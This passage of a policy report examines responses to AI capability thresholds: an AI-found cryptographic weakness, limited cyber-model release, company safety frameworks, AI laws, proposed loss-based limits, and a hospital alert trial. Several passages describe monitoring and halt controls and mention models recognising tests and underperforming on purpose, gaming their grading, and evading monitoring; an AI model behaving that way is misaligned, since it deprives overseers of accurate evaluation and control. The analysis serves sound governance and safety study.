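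| Anthropic and OpenAI, for their own systems | Several years away | First half of 2027, with critical systems sooner |
| Google | 2029 | Plans to move faster |
| Highest-priority British systems | End of 2030 | No change |

Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what the weaknesses are, made the largest change. That is some evidence that they think the problem is serious, though their modern systems are also easier to update than a power station's. Britain kept its timetable even after its officials learned of the discovery. Whitehouse said the dates were not optional and estimated that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70 percent of British internet traffic.

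Defenders were lucky that AI found these weaknesses in 2026. If it had found them in 2016, they might have waited years for a replacement they could trust. A warning is far more useful when a response is ready, and cryptographers preparing for quantum computers had already provided most of one. Willison (2026) quotes Green's view in July that, with the transition already under way, this "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking cryptography.

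The replacement protects nobody until it is installed, and it cannot protect messages that an attacker has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later. Suppose a ministry needs three years to migrate and has documents that must stay secret for ten. A document copied on the last day before the migration must stay secret for another ten years, so the ministry is safe only if nobody can make the attack practical within 13 years. If it migrates in one year, that period falls to 11 years, and it sends two fewer years of messages under the old system.

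AI may also find problems in the replacement standards. On November 30, Anthropic published separate research on the mathematics behind two of them. The company found no practical way to break them, but said it was "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. NIST said it remained confident in the standards, and outside cryptographers judged that the research did not threaten cryptography in use. On December 3, Britain's NCSC published *Cryptographic agility*, a guide advising organisations to make sure they can change their cryptography again. Those that do will also be able to respond to a later warning, provided that researchers have another sound method to offer.

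### Secrecy and the pause in research

Keeping this weakness secret harms defenders less than keeping most weaknesses secret would, because an organisation that is replacing all its older public-key cryptography does not need to know which method is weak. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that NSA guidance told operators to find and remove several methods that the government had not approved. But an organisation that can afford to replace only half its systems this year would want to know which ones to replace first.

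The silence also encouraged guessing. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than 20 percent of its value. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) fears that frightened organisations will take down important systems by rushing their migrations. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak publicly, with NIST speaking for the government. This would probably help organisations set priorities, but each extra detail could also help an attacker rediscover the weakness.

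The government had prepared a replacement for the cryptography, but it seems to have improvised its response to the AI research. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Anthropic had been holding back since October and Google since November. The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules, or which agency would enforce them.

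OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to make such decisions about encryption. Critics told Reuters that the plan was not feasible, partly because the companies employ many foreign researchers who might not get clearances. Rivals abroad could also continue, and some experts put the best Chinese models only about 90 days behind the leading American ones. Nobody knows whether a model that catches up in general ability would find the same weaknesses, but 90 days is far shorter than a migration that ends in 2030.

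A long pause on all AI-powered cryptography research would also make it harder to find flaws in the new standards before everyone depends on them. Anthropic and OpenAI argued in their joint statement that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. The new standards need that testing especially now that many organisations are hurrying to adopt them. There is a much stronger case for restricting only the sharing of working attacks on systems still in use.

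The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both gathers intelligence and protects secrets. Soghoian told Reuters that outsiders never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". In this case, the agency urged operators to replace the weak cryptography, which is what a defender would do. But outsiders do not know how long the agency had known about the weaknesses before it did so.

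### Giving defenders the first use of a model

An AI model that can find a flaw in a program can help its developers fix it or help an attacker break in. Anthropic showed at the launch of Mythos Preview that the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own.

OpenAI announced on September 1 that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly soon, but to limit the most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first.

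OpenAI had planned to halt at that level until it specified safeguards. The release plan is consistent with that halt if restricted access was one of those safeguards. In that case, the company had found a response for a threshold that originally had none. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong reason to choose a safeguard that allowed a release.

Restricting the model at first gives defenders a head start. Trusted testers can search important software for flaws and report them to the developers, who can publish fixes before attackers have an equally capable model. Hospitals and small companies do not need access to the model if they install the fixes. But the plan works only if the head start is longer than the time needed to find the flaws, fix them and install the fixes. If testers find a flaw on day 30, the developers take 20 days to fix it, and a rival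 releases a similar model on day 90, users have 40 days to install the fix. A hospital that takes four months to install it is exposed for about 80 days after the rival's release.

On August 27, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 others warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They said the likely targets included hospitals and water treatment plants. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes their hope that people would use the "defenders' window" to make the digital world more secure.

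Even a developer close to the danger can be slow to act. OpenAI admitted in the same week that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack on Hugging Face, which had led it to pause training. A limited release also doesn't restrict capable models that other companies have already made available. It gives people time to install patches, and its value depends on whether they do.

### The strain on patching

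AI had already increased the number of flaws that needed fixing. Goldstein (2026) reports in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* that Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in November and that Apple fixed more than 300 in a single release in October. Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official who has also run technology for the city of Chicago and a hedge fund, expects the numbers to climb as AI models search more software.

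Those totals overstate the number of separate jobs because companies put many fixes in one update, but a larger update still gives staff more changes to test. Suppose a hospital can test and install 200 changes a month and receives 300. After six months it has 600 waiting, or three months' work. Warning the hospital about more flaws would only lengthen the queue, unless the warning helped staff decide which flaws to fix first.

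An organisation may have less than three months to fix a flaw. In October, the NSA told organisations to patch flaws in PHP, a programming language used by most of the world's websites, or take the affected systems offline. AI had helped find the flaws, and attackers were exploiting them within days. Attackers can also examine a published patch to work out what it repairs, and Google reported in November that hackers were using AI tools to do this.

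Goldstein used to let patches "bake in" by waiting for other organisations to discover whether the patches broke anything. If waiting two weeks avoids a 2 percent chance of an outage that would do 50 units of damage, it prevents 1 unit of damage on average. If an attack would do 100 units of damage and has a 0.5 percent chance of happening during the wait, the expected damage from waiting is 0.5 units, so waiting is sensible. If AI helps attackers and raises that chance to 5 percent, the expected damage rises to 5 units. The organisation should then patch at once, but each patch will still carry a 2 percent chance of an outage, so some outages are to be expected even when it responds correctly.

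A series of outages in November 2026 drew attention to that risk. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) sets out the explanations for them.

| Outage | Explanation from the organisation | Reported link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, November 11 | Partly a hidden defect in a network fix that it began installing over the summer | Microsoft said AI was not the cause |
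| Federal Aviation Administration, November 13 | A malfunction in its network | None |
| JPMorgan Chase, November 16 | A software bug | None |
| Apple, November 17 | An internal update | None |
| NSA, November 17 | Scheduled routine maintenance | The director of national intelligence blamed patching after the PHP alert |

The Trump administration said there was no indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. Only the NSA outage has a reported connection to AI, and it is indirect. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had failed to restart properly after staff patched the flaws. His account may be compatible with the agency's, since installing patches can be part of routine maintenance. The other outages show how easily ordinary changes can disrupt large systems. The aviation fault grounded flights across the country for more than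 four hours.

The strain also reflects years of neglect. Goldstein cites a 2026 survey by the consulting firm KPMG in which 40 percent of US technology leaders reported weekly disruptions caused by weaknesses in their basic systems. NCSC's *Cyber chief* similarly warns that buying "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed to AI that can uncover old flaws. More money for maintenance would help even if nobody had set a capability threshold. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI was not quite as good at creating patches as at exploiting flaws. If that changes, developers may write fixes much faster, but each organisation will still have to install them without breaking anything.

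### Preparation for a different alarm

The people who received the cryptographic warning could do a great deal centrally. NIST had already chosen the standards, and a few companies could update the browsers, phones and online services that millions of people use. Whitehouse said people with reputable services and automatic updates would get the newer protection without doing anything. Older equipment is slower to update, and some of it cannot be updated at all.

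Developers can write each software fix centrally, but thousands of organisations may have to test and install it themselves, sometimes within days. The cryptographic migration can be spread over years because officials see no immediate threat. Of the four ways a response can be missing, the software case mainly involves too little capacity, while the cryptographic case involves a known safeguard that takes a long time to install.

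OpenAI's limited release responded to the AI capability itself, but it relied on a patching system that organisations had built for slower attackers. The post-quantum standards turned out to be more useful, although they had nothing to do with AI. General preparation can therefore matter more than matching a safeguard precisely to a threshold. A hospital that lists its systems, pays to maintain them and practises restoring them after a failed update is better prepared for several kinds of emergency, including some that nobody has identified.

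The cryptographic case is a fairly weak reason to leave a threshold without a planned response. Cryptographers had a replacement because they had spent years working on a specific danger, with public standards and deadlines, and the replacement happened to solve a second problem. There is no reason to expect the same luck with a model that pursues its own goals. The case supports starting work on safeguards early, even when the danger is uncertain, and designing them to be useful against more than one threat.

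In December 2026 it was too early to know whether either response had prevented much harm. Outsiders could not know how many attacks there would have been if OpenAI had released all of Astra's cyber capabilities at once. If the companies published the figures, outsiders could measure how many serious flaws the trusted testers found and how many organisations installed the fixes before attacks began. The cryptographic migration will be easier to check. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to finish theirs by the middle of 2027, and NIST's new schedule will show how much faster it thinks everyone else can migrate.

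## What other companies' frameworks and the law require after a threshold is crossed

Suppose that in January 2027, testers at an AI company report that a new model could help an expert create a dangerous new virus. The company already uses the model internally and plans to release it in a month, but has no safeguards designed for this capability. Nobody has stolen or misused the model, so there has been no incident. An international pledge, the company's own framework and several laws might all apply, and they differ in who has to act, how soon, and whether anyone outside the company can force it to act.

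### The Seoul commitments

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, promised to set out "explicit processes" for models whose risks meet or exceed their thresholds. A company may develop and deploy such a model further only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all if safeguards cannot keep the risk below that level.

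The imagined company has promised to stop until it has safeguards, but the company itself sets the threshold, estimates the remaining risk and decides when a case is extreme. It has no deadline for acting on a particular result, and no official can enforce the promise. A company could also claim to have an explicit process if its policy said only that a committee would meet and decide.

In Seoul, 27 nations and the European Union agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that no authoritative set existed by January 2026. The companies' cyber thresholds it compares differed enough that the same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. Amazon's threshold concerned help for a moderately skilled attacker. One condition set by Magic, a smaller developer, was a tenfold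 drop in what it costs an expert to discover new flaws. xAI relied on a "basic refusal policy", while Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk but had no threshold.

### OpenAI's levels and its instruction to halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for each of three capabilities. OpenAI applied this version to its Astra model in September 2026.

| Capability | High level | Safeguards required at High | Critical level |
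|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Meaningfully helps people with basic training create known threats | Security controls, and protection against misuse before release | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work on a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks | The same, plus protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems on its own, or carries out novel attacks given only a goal |
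| AI self-improvement | Equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Security controls | Fully automates AI research |

The imagined model would be at the Critical level for biology. For all three capabilities, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development at that level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Taken literally, this would let OpenAI resume work once it had specified them. But the framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so the sensible reading is that OpenAI has to build them too.

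The report would reach people with a duty to deal with it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The framework sets no deadline for these steps, although the company promises to begin work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal finding. The group also tries to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which is reasonable for most problems but hard to reconcile with an instruction to halt.

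Even at High, where OpenAI describes the safeguards in some detail, it is hard to tell when they are good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 forum post, called the misuse safeguards "fine directions" but found it very unclear what level of assurance would suffice. A company that lists measures without saying how well they must work still has to settle the hardest question after a threshold is crossed, which is whether those measures are enough.

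OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable protection. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

These conditions are stricter than a general permission to follow rivals, but they give less protection than they seem to. Suppose OpenAI blocks 90 percent of attempts to misuse a capability and a rival blocks 20 percent. OpenAI could drop to 30 percent and still be more protective than the rival. The main restraint would be the requirement that overall risk not rise much, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had. If several companies had the same clause, the least careful one would set the baseline for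 all of them.

### How OpenAI used the instruction

OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. It was still rewriting the document in August 2026, when Astra approached the cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its response to Astra is therefore the best available evidence of what happens when a model approaches a threshold before the company has finished planning for it.

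OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said the company could not rule out that its model Astra had critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security controls and let the rest continue. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reported that the company had paused one type of training for two weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. That run restarted on August 28, and on September 1 the company declared that Astra was at Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later.

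OpenAI thus went from an alarm to a release in 27 days, for a threshold whose safeguards it had not specified when it wrote the framework. It could move this quickly because it already had safeguards to build on. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company had strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February, when it first treated a model as High. About six months of practice at this lower threshold raised q, the chance of finishing a response in time in the worked example.

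It is less clear that OpenAI followed its own instruction. A strict reading would have required it to stop all development of Astra until it had a Critical standard. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet confirmed the capability on August 7, and that the work it allowed already met stronger controls. The framework supports either reading, which is a weakness in a rule meant to apply when the company is under pressure to continue.

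The safeguards improved measurably. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for the previous model. Other layers, such as classifiers, would have to catch the remaining 8.5 percent. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored, so the response required substantial extra computing power on an ongoing basis.

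Some of OpenAI's newer safeguards include deadlines, which the framework lacks. Under the monitoring system it described in August, staff who receive a top-priority alert have 30 minutes to show that it is false. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes more safeguards from November. OpenAI trains models in environments without internet access, stops the work automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

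This fully counts as a planned response, because somebody knows what to do and has the means to do it. But it addresses a model's behaviour, so it would not cover the virus result, where the model became capable of something dangerous without misbehaving.

### Google DeepMind's earlier warning level

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is built around critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without additional safeguards. In April 2026, the company added a lower set of tracked capability levels in some areas. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the change, these lower levels trigger a proportionate assessment and safeguards when a risk is significant but not yet critical.

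Google's tracked level is a good way to handle a threshold whose full response is unknown. If Google had built the imagined model, its staff might already have investigated the problem when the model reached that level, with a response small enough for the company to carry out. The tracked level is also close to the earlier, less demanding kind of threshold that Anthropic has said it may add. The extra level will produce more false alarms, but each should take less work to handle if the first response is an assessment.

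According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company policies, Google cannot deploy a model broadly until an internal governance body approves a written safety case. Under this rule, the imagined company would struggle to write a convincing safety case without safeguards, and its planned release would have to wait. However, the company would still choose who reviews the safety case, and the rule gives less guidance on what should happen during the month before the release.

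The April update also raised the security standard for misuse risks to Level 2 on RAND's five-level scale, plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Anthropic recommends security closer to Level 4 for models that can help develop new weapons. A company that met only Google's standard would probably leave the imagined model exposed to theft by a capable government.

According to ConductAtlas, Google acknowledges that some of its monitoring tools are still in development and that its security measures provide their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them too. The second point is true, since an attacker who cannot steal one company's model can try another's. Unlike OpenAI's clause about rivals, it does not by itself allow Google to relax anything, but managers who wanted to postpone expensive security could still cite it.

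### How well companies connect thresholds to safeguards

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 study that quoted OpenAI's instruction to halt, scored the published frameworks of 12 companies. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, rated each company on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recorded supporting quotations and their reasoning for every score.

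Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 percent, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice among the 12 companies on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with every company's best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Choosing and monitoring safeguards | 21% | 54% |
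| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The link between thresholds and safeguards falls mainly in the last of the four areas. The researchers wanted each company to define a measurable sign of danger and a measurable safeguard standard that it must meet once that sign appears. They also wanted the company to explain why meeting the standard would keep the risk tolerable, and to pause if it could not meet it. A company with every best practice in this area would have scored only 39 percent, the lowest of the four. Unlike risk committees, which companies can copy from banks, safeguards for a model that can design viruses have no existing standard to copy.

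The companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards, without specifying them in advance. For loss of control over a model, they mostly described open research questions. Most used phrases such as "may consider" about pausing, and it was often unclear who could make or veto the decision. All 12 scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. An outsider who read the imagined company's framework on the day of the virus result probably could not predict what the company would do.

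The scores need some caution because the researchers judged whether a document contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was good or the company kept it. The 54 percent figure is also probably slightly too high, because taking the highest of 12 partly subjective scores on each criterion will pick up some generous mistakes. Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors, had led the work on the benchmark it used, so the companies were scored against one group's idea of good practice.

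The ranking is also less informative than the details, because a framework can earn points for a clear commitment that the company later decides it cannot keep. Anthropic scored highest and, two months later, withdrew its implied promise to pause.

### Duties to report and powers to stop

Laws could make these promises harder to abandon. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose most capable general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". A company can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Signatories define tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached, and describe in general terms the safeguards each tier would need. They give their framework to the EU's AI Office and promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

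The Code therefore addresses the missing response more directly than the American state laws do, since a signatory has to write something about safeguards for a tier it has not reached. If that description is general, it may still express a hope rather than a plan. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that experts have not agreed on what it means.

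California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, which can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

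The virus result would probably not count as an incident, because nobody has been hurt, nobody has stolen the model, and the model has not deceived its developers. In that case, the 24-hour and 15-day deadlines would not apply. California might learn about the result from the next quarterly summary, which could arrive after the planned release. An employee who thought the danger was serious could tell the authorities sooner, and the law protects some employees who do.

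New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature originally passed a version that would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have given the developer of the imagined model a rule for when not to release it. The state dropped the ban in amendments agreed with the governor. The amended law is close to California's but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

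| Law | What the company has to report or publish | Largest fine | Power to keep the model off the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Framework to the AI Office; report on the model around its release in Europe; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if higher | Yes, in the European market |
| California's SB 53 | Public framework; report at release; regular summaries on internal use; critical incidents | $1 million per violation | No |
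| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California, with incidents reported within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |

Of these authorities, only the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act, can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It gained enforcement powers over such models in August 2026. Those powers apply to the European market, so the Commission could delay the imagined release in Paris much more easily than end the model's internal use in California.

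The fines differ as much as the powers. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so a California fine of that size would hardly affect a decision about a major release. A fine of 3 percent of annual revenue would be $600 million, or about 11 days' worth, but even this might be less than the cost of a long pause. A violation would also attract publicity and perhaps lawsuits, which might worry a company more than the fine.

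California's enforcement depends on which promises a company puts in its legal document. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is unclear what would count as a violation. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the California and EU rules. It described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation, but said that the Preparedness Framework included internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. If the instruction to halt at Critical is one of those practices, California may be unable to fine OpenAI for ignoring it. Anthropic also keeps a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

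Separate documents have a legitimate use, since a company may hesitate to publish an ambitious goal if missing it is an offence. But they also let the company choose which of its promises are legally enforceable, and it has most reason to exclude a promise to take burdensome action in response to an uncertain warning.

No general US law would let the government stop the imagined release. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have let the government block a model, but only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite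 it.

A court hearing protects companies from an official who misreads a test or wants to punish a political opponent. But the proposed standard is poorly suited to the kind of alarms developers have had so far. Only 47 percent of the alarms in the worked example are correct, so the government could not show even that danger was more likely than not. Yet the 90 percent response is worth using whenever the probability of danger is above about 22 percent. A judge applying the law correctly would therefore often have to allow a release that, by this calculation, should be delayed.

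The word "imminent" is a second obstacle, because an expert might need many months to turn the model's advice into a virus. The government could block the release more easily later, with evidence of an actual plot, but by then people might have been using the model for months. A short delay on weaker evidence, followed by a full hearing, would fit this danger better.

### Whether governments have a plan

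A company could also tell the government about the virus result, even if the law didn't require it. The officials it told would need to know who could check the biology, who could ask for a delay, and which laboratories and health agencies to warn, but few are publicly known to have rehearsed this.

The closest American preparations concern cybersecurity. In June 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident, with more than 50 specialists. It held another that September and published a playbook in January 2025 for sharing information about such incidents. Such exercises establish who should contact whom, which is useful in any emergency. But they mostly deal with attacks on AI systems or attacks that use them, where there is already a victim and some damage to contain, while officials facing the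 virus result would have only a disputed test to act on.

California's SB 53 has the state's Office of Emergency Services receive and review incident reports and pass information on, so the information at least reaches people who manage emergencies. But the law does not say what the office should do about a dangerous model, and the office has no power to stop one.

Governments could prepare without knowing how to make the model safe. They could plan how to ask synthetic DNA companies to screen orders more strictly, and how to alert the laboratories that watch for new diseases. At its Critical level for biology, OpenAI likewise plans to contribute to public policy and pandemic preparedness, as well as halt development. These measures would also help against a virus unrelated to AI. But an ambiguous biology result would be harder to act on than the confirmed cryptographic weaknesses of December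 2026, and officials would have less idea of what to recommend.

### OpenAI's proposed limits on capability

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits that would apply before a model became too capable for its developers to oversee. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits with a shared measure (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would need adequate safeguards before each increase in capability (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

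Pachocki's suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model in pretraining sees part of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Its loss is lower when it gives a higher probability to the piece that actually comes next:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the actual next piece)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model typically gives the correct piece of text a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely options. If that probability rises to one in three, its perplexity falls to 3. Under a perplexity limit, a company would promise not to train a model that went below a set number until the company's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

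Loss has advantages as a measure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on December 4 and published Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A company could therefore tell that it was nearing a limit before it had a finished model to sell, when stopping is cheaper. Loss is also a continuous number, so outsiders could track progress toward a limit over several years. A model that has not yet had its second stage of training is also probably less able to recognise a test and underperform on purpose.

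Kaplan nevertheless saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply. One is that loss does not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which it learns to solve problems and write code. The figures below compare pretraining loss with a general index of capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
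|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o with the same loss. If companies had agreed on a limit of 0.89, it would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was the more capable of the two by 12 points. Anthropic's models show the same pattern, as the index rose from 130 to 140 across three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses.

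Companies could also shift a model's measured loss without changing the danger much, by training it differently or changing the test format. Each company measures loss with its own code, so only the slopes of their loss curves are comparable. A limit that applied to every company would need a common test, probably run by someone independent.

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on loss would push companies to shift effort to reinforcement learning, where the limit would not apply. He thought this could be more dangerous. Paul Christiano and others worry that reinforcement learning teaches models to game their grading. If they are right, a company that obeyed the limit could end up with a model about as capable as the one it gave up but harder to trust.

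These objections are strong against a limit based on loss alone, but weaker against Pachocki's full proposal, which would base limits on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan also favoured several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He offered to share data with OpenAI. The two companies' positions are closer than they appear from the argument over perplexity, though companies would have more to argue about if a limit used several measures and only one reached its level.

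Under the proposal, a company would promise not to go past a limit, but it would not know what it had to achieve before continuing until somebody defined the milestone for understanding and monitoring. OpenAI's halt at Critical has the same gap. The new proposal has two advantages over it. The first limit could be close to what models can do now, so the pause would be short enough to be believable, and if rivals adopted the same limit, a company would have much less reason to break it.

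Pachocki envisioned each company adopting the limits on its own, so no one could yet force a company that changed its mind to comply. The milestone he chose also makes it hard to predict how long a pause would last. The UK's AI Security Institute has found that models are getting harder to monitor. If that continues, a company that kept its promise could be less able to oversee its models when it reached a limit than when it signed.

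## Kidney injury alerts in hospitals, where no treatment was proven

AI developers have raised too few capability alarms for anyone to measure what the alarms achieved. Hospital researchers have much more data. In one American trial, software generated more than 226,000 alerts about a kidney condition that had no proven treatment. The researchers hid the alerts for about half the patients to see whether the other patients did better.

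### A condition that doctors often miss

About 15 percent of hospital patients develop acute kidney injury, an abrupt decline in the kidneys' ability to filter the blood. It usually causes no symptoms, so doctors look for it by measuring creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter less. They diagnose it if creatinine rises by at least 0.3 milligrams per decilitre within 48 hours, or reaches 1.5 times the patient's lowest level of the past week.

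A rise from 0.8 to 1.2 in two days meets both conditions, but 1.2 is normal for many adults, so a doctor who sees only the latest result may miss the rise. Hoste, Kashani and colleagues (2016) point out in *Impact of electronic-alerting of acute kidney injury* that a proper check means finding an earlier result, comparing the dates and calculating urine output for the patient's weight. A computer can compare the blood results every time the laboratory reports a new one.

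Hospitals record acute kidney injury in fewer than half of the patients who have it, according to the report of the American trial, *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). Patients with the condition are also nearly ten times as likely to die in hospital as other patients. Much of that difference probably reflects how ill these patients already were, so it is a poor guide to how many lives an alert could save.

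Doctors could take sensible steps to treat kidney injury, such as stopping medicines that harm the kidneys, correcting dehydration and treating infections. Dialysis can take over the kidneys' work if they fail. But the condition has many causes, and nobody had proved that any of these measures reliably stopped it from getting worse. Hospitals installed alerts assuming that if doctors recognised the condition more often, they would treat it better and more patients would recover.

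NHS England made detection compulsory on that assumption in a June 2014 directive. It wrote that patients were dying and suffering severe harm because of delays in detecting kidney injury (NHS England, 2014). It estimated that the condition contributed to 100,000 hospital deaths, and cited a national enquiry's estimate that a quarter to a third of cases were preventable. Hospitals with laboratories had until March 9, 2015, to install a standard algorithm that compared each creatinine result with the patient's earlier ones.

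The directive specified detection precisely but was vague about what should follow, and NHS England promised to develop tools and interventions later. *Acute Kidney Injury Warning Algorithm Best Practice Guidance* (Hill and Selby, 2014) said that only the detection step was mandatory and that hospitals should work out locally how to alert doctors. It suggested attaching a comment asking doctors to review the patient urgently and consider harmful medicines, blockages, hydration and infection.

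Hill and Selby were more cautious about alerting family doctors, whose knowledge of the condition varied widely. They warned that alerting them too early could cause unnecessary hospital admissions and lead doctors to disengage. The health service therefore planned to withhold these alerts until April 2016, when family doctors would have guidance on what to do. It did not delay alerts to hospital doctors, although it had not finished working out how they should respond either.

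The alerts also had false positives. If a nurse takes blood from an arm with a drip in it, the reading may be too low, and the next accurate one will look like a sudden rise. Two national reviews in 2021 also found significant variation in how English laboratories used the algorithm, according to GIRFT's *Tackling unwarranted variation in the detection and alerting of acute kidney injury*.

Hoste and other specialists met in September 2015, six months after the English deadline, and concluded that the evidence for alerts was insufficient and that notifying a doctor was not enough by itself. They wanted hospitals to combine alerts with clear guidelines or a care bundle, a short list of steps that staff carry out together. The first randomised trial, at the University of Pennsylvania, had already found no benefit. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review of the research, reports that care and outcomes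 were no different for the 1,201 patients with alerts than for the 1,192 without.

### The Yale trial

Wilson and colleagues then ran a larger trial in six hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System. Between March 2018 and December 2019, they enrolled 6,030 adults with kidney injury. When a clinician opened a patient's record, the software randomly assigned the patient to alerts or usual care. For the 3,059 patients in the alert group, anyone who could order treatment saw a pop-up each time they opened the record, unless they had agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis in the previous 48 hours.

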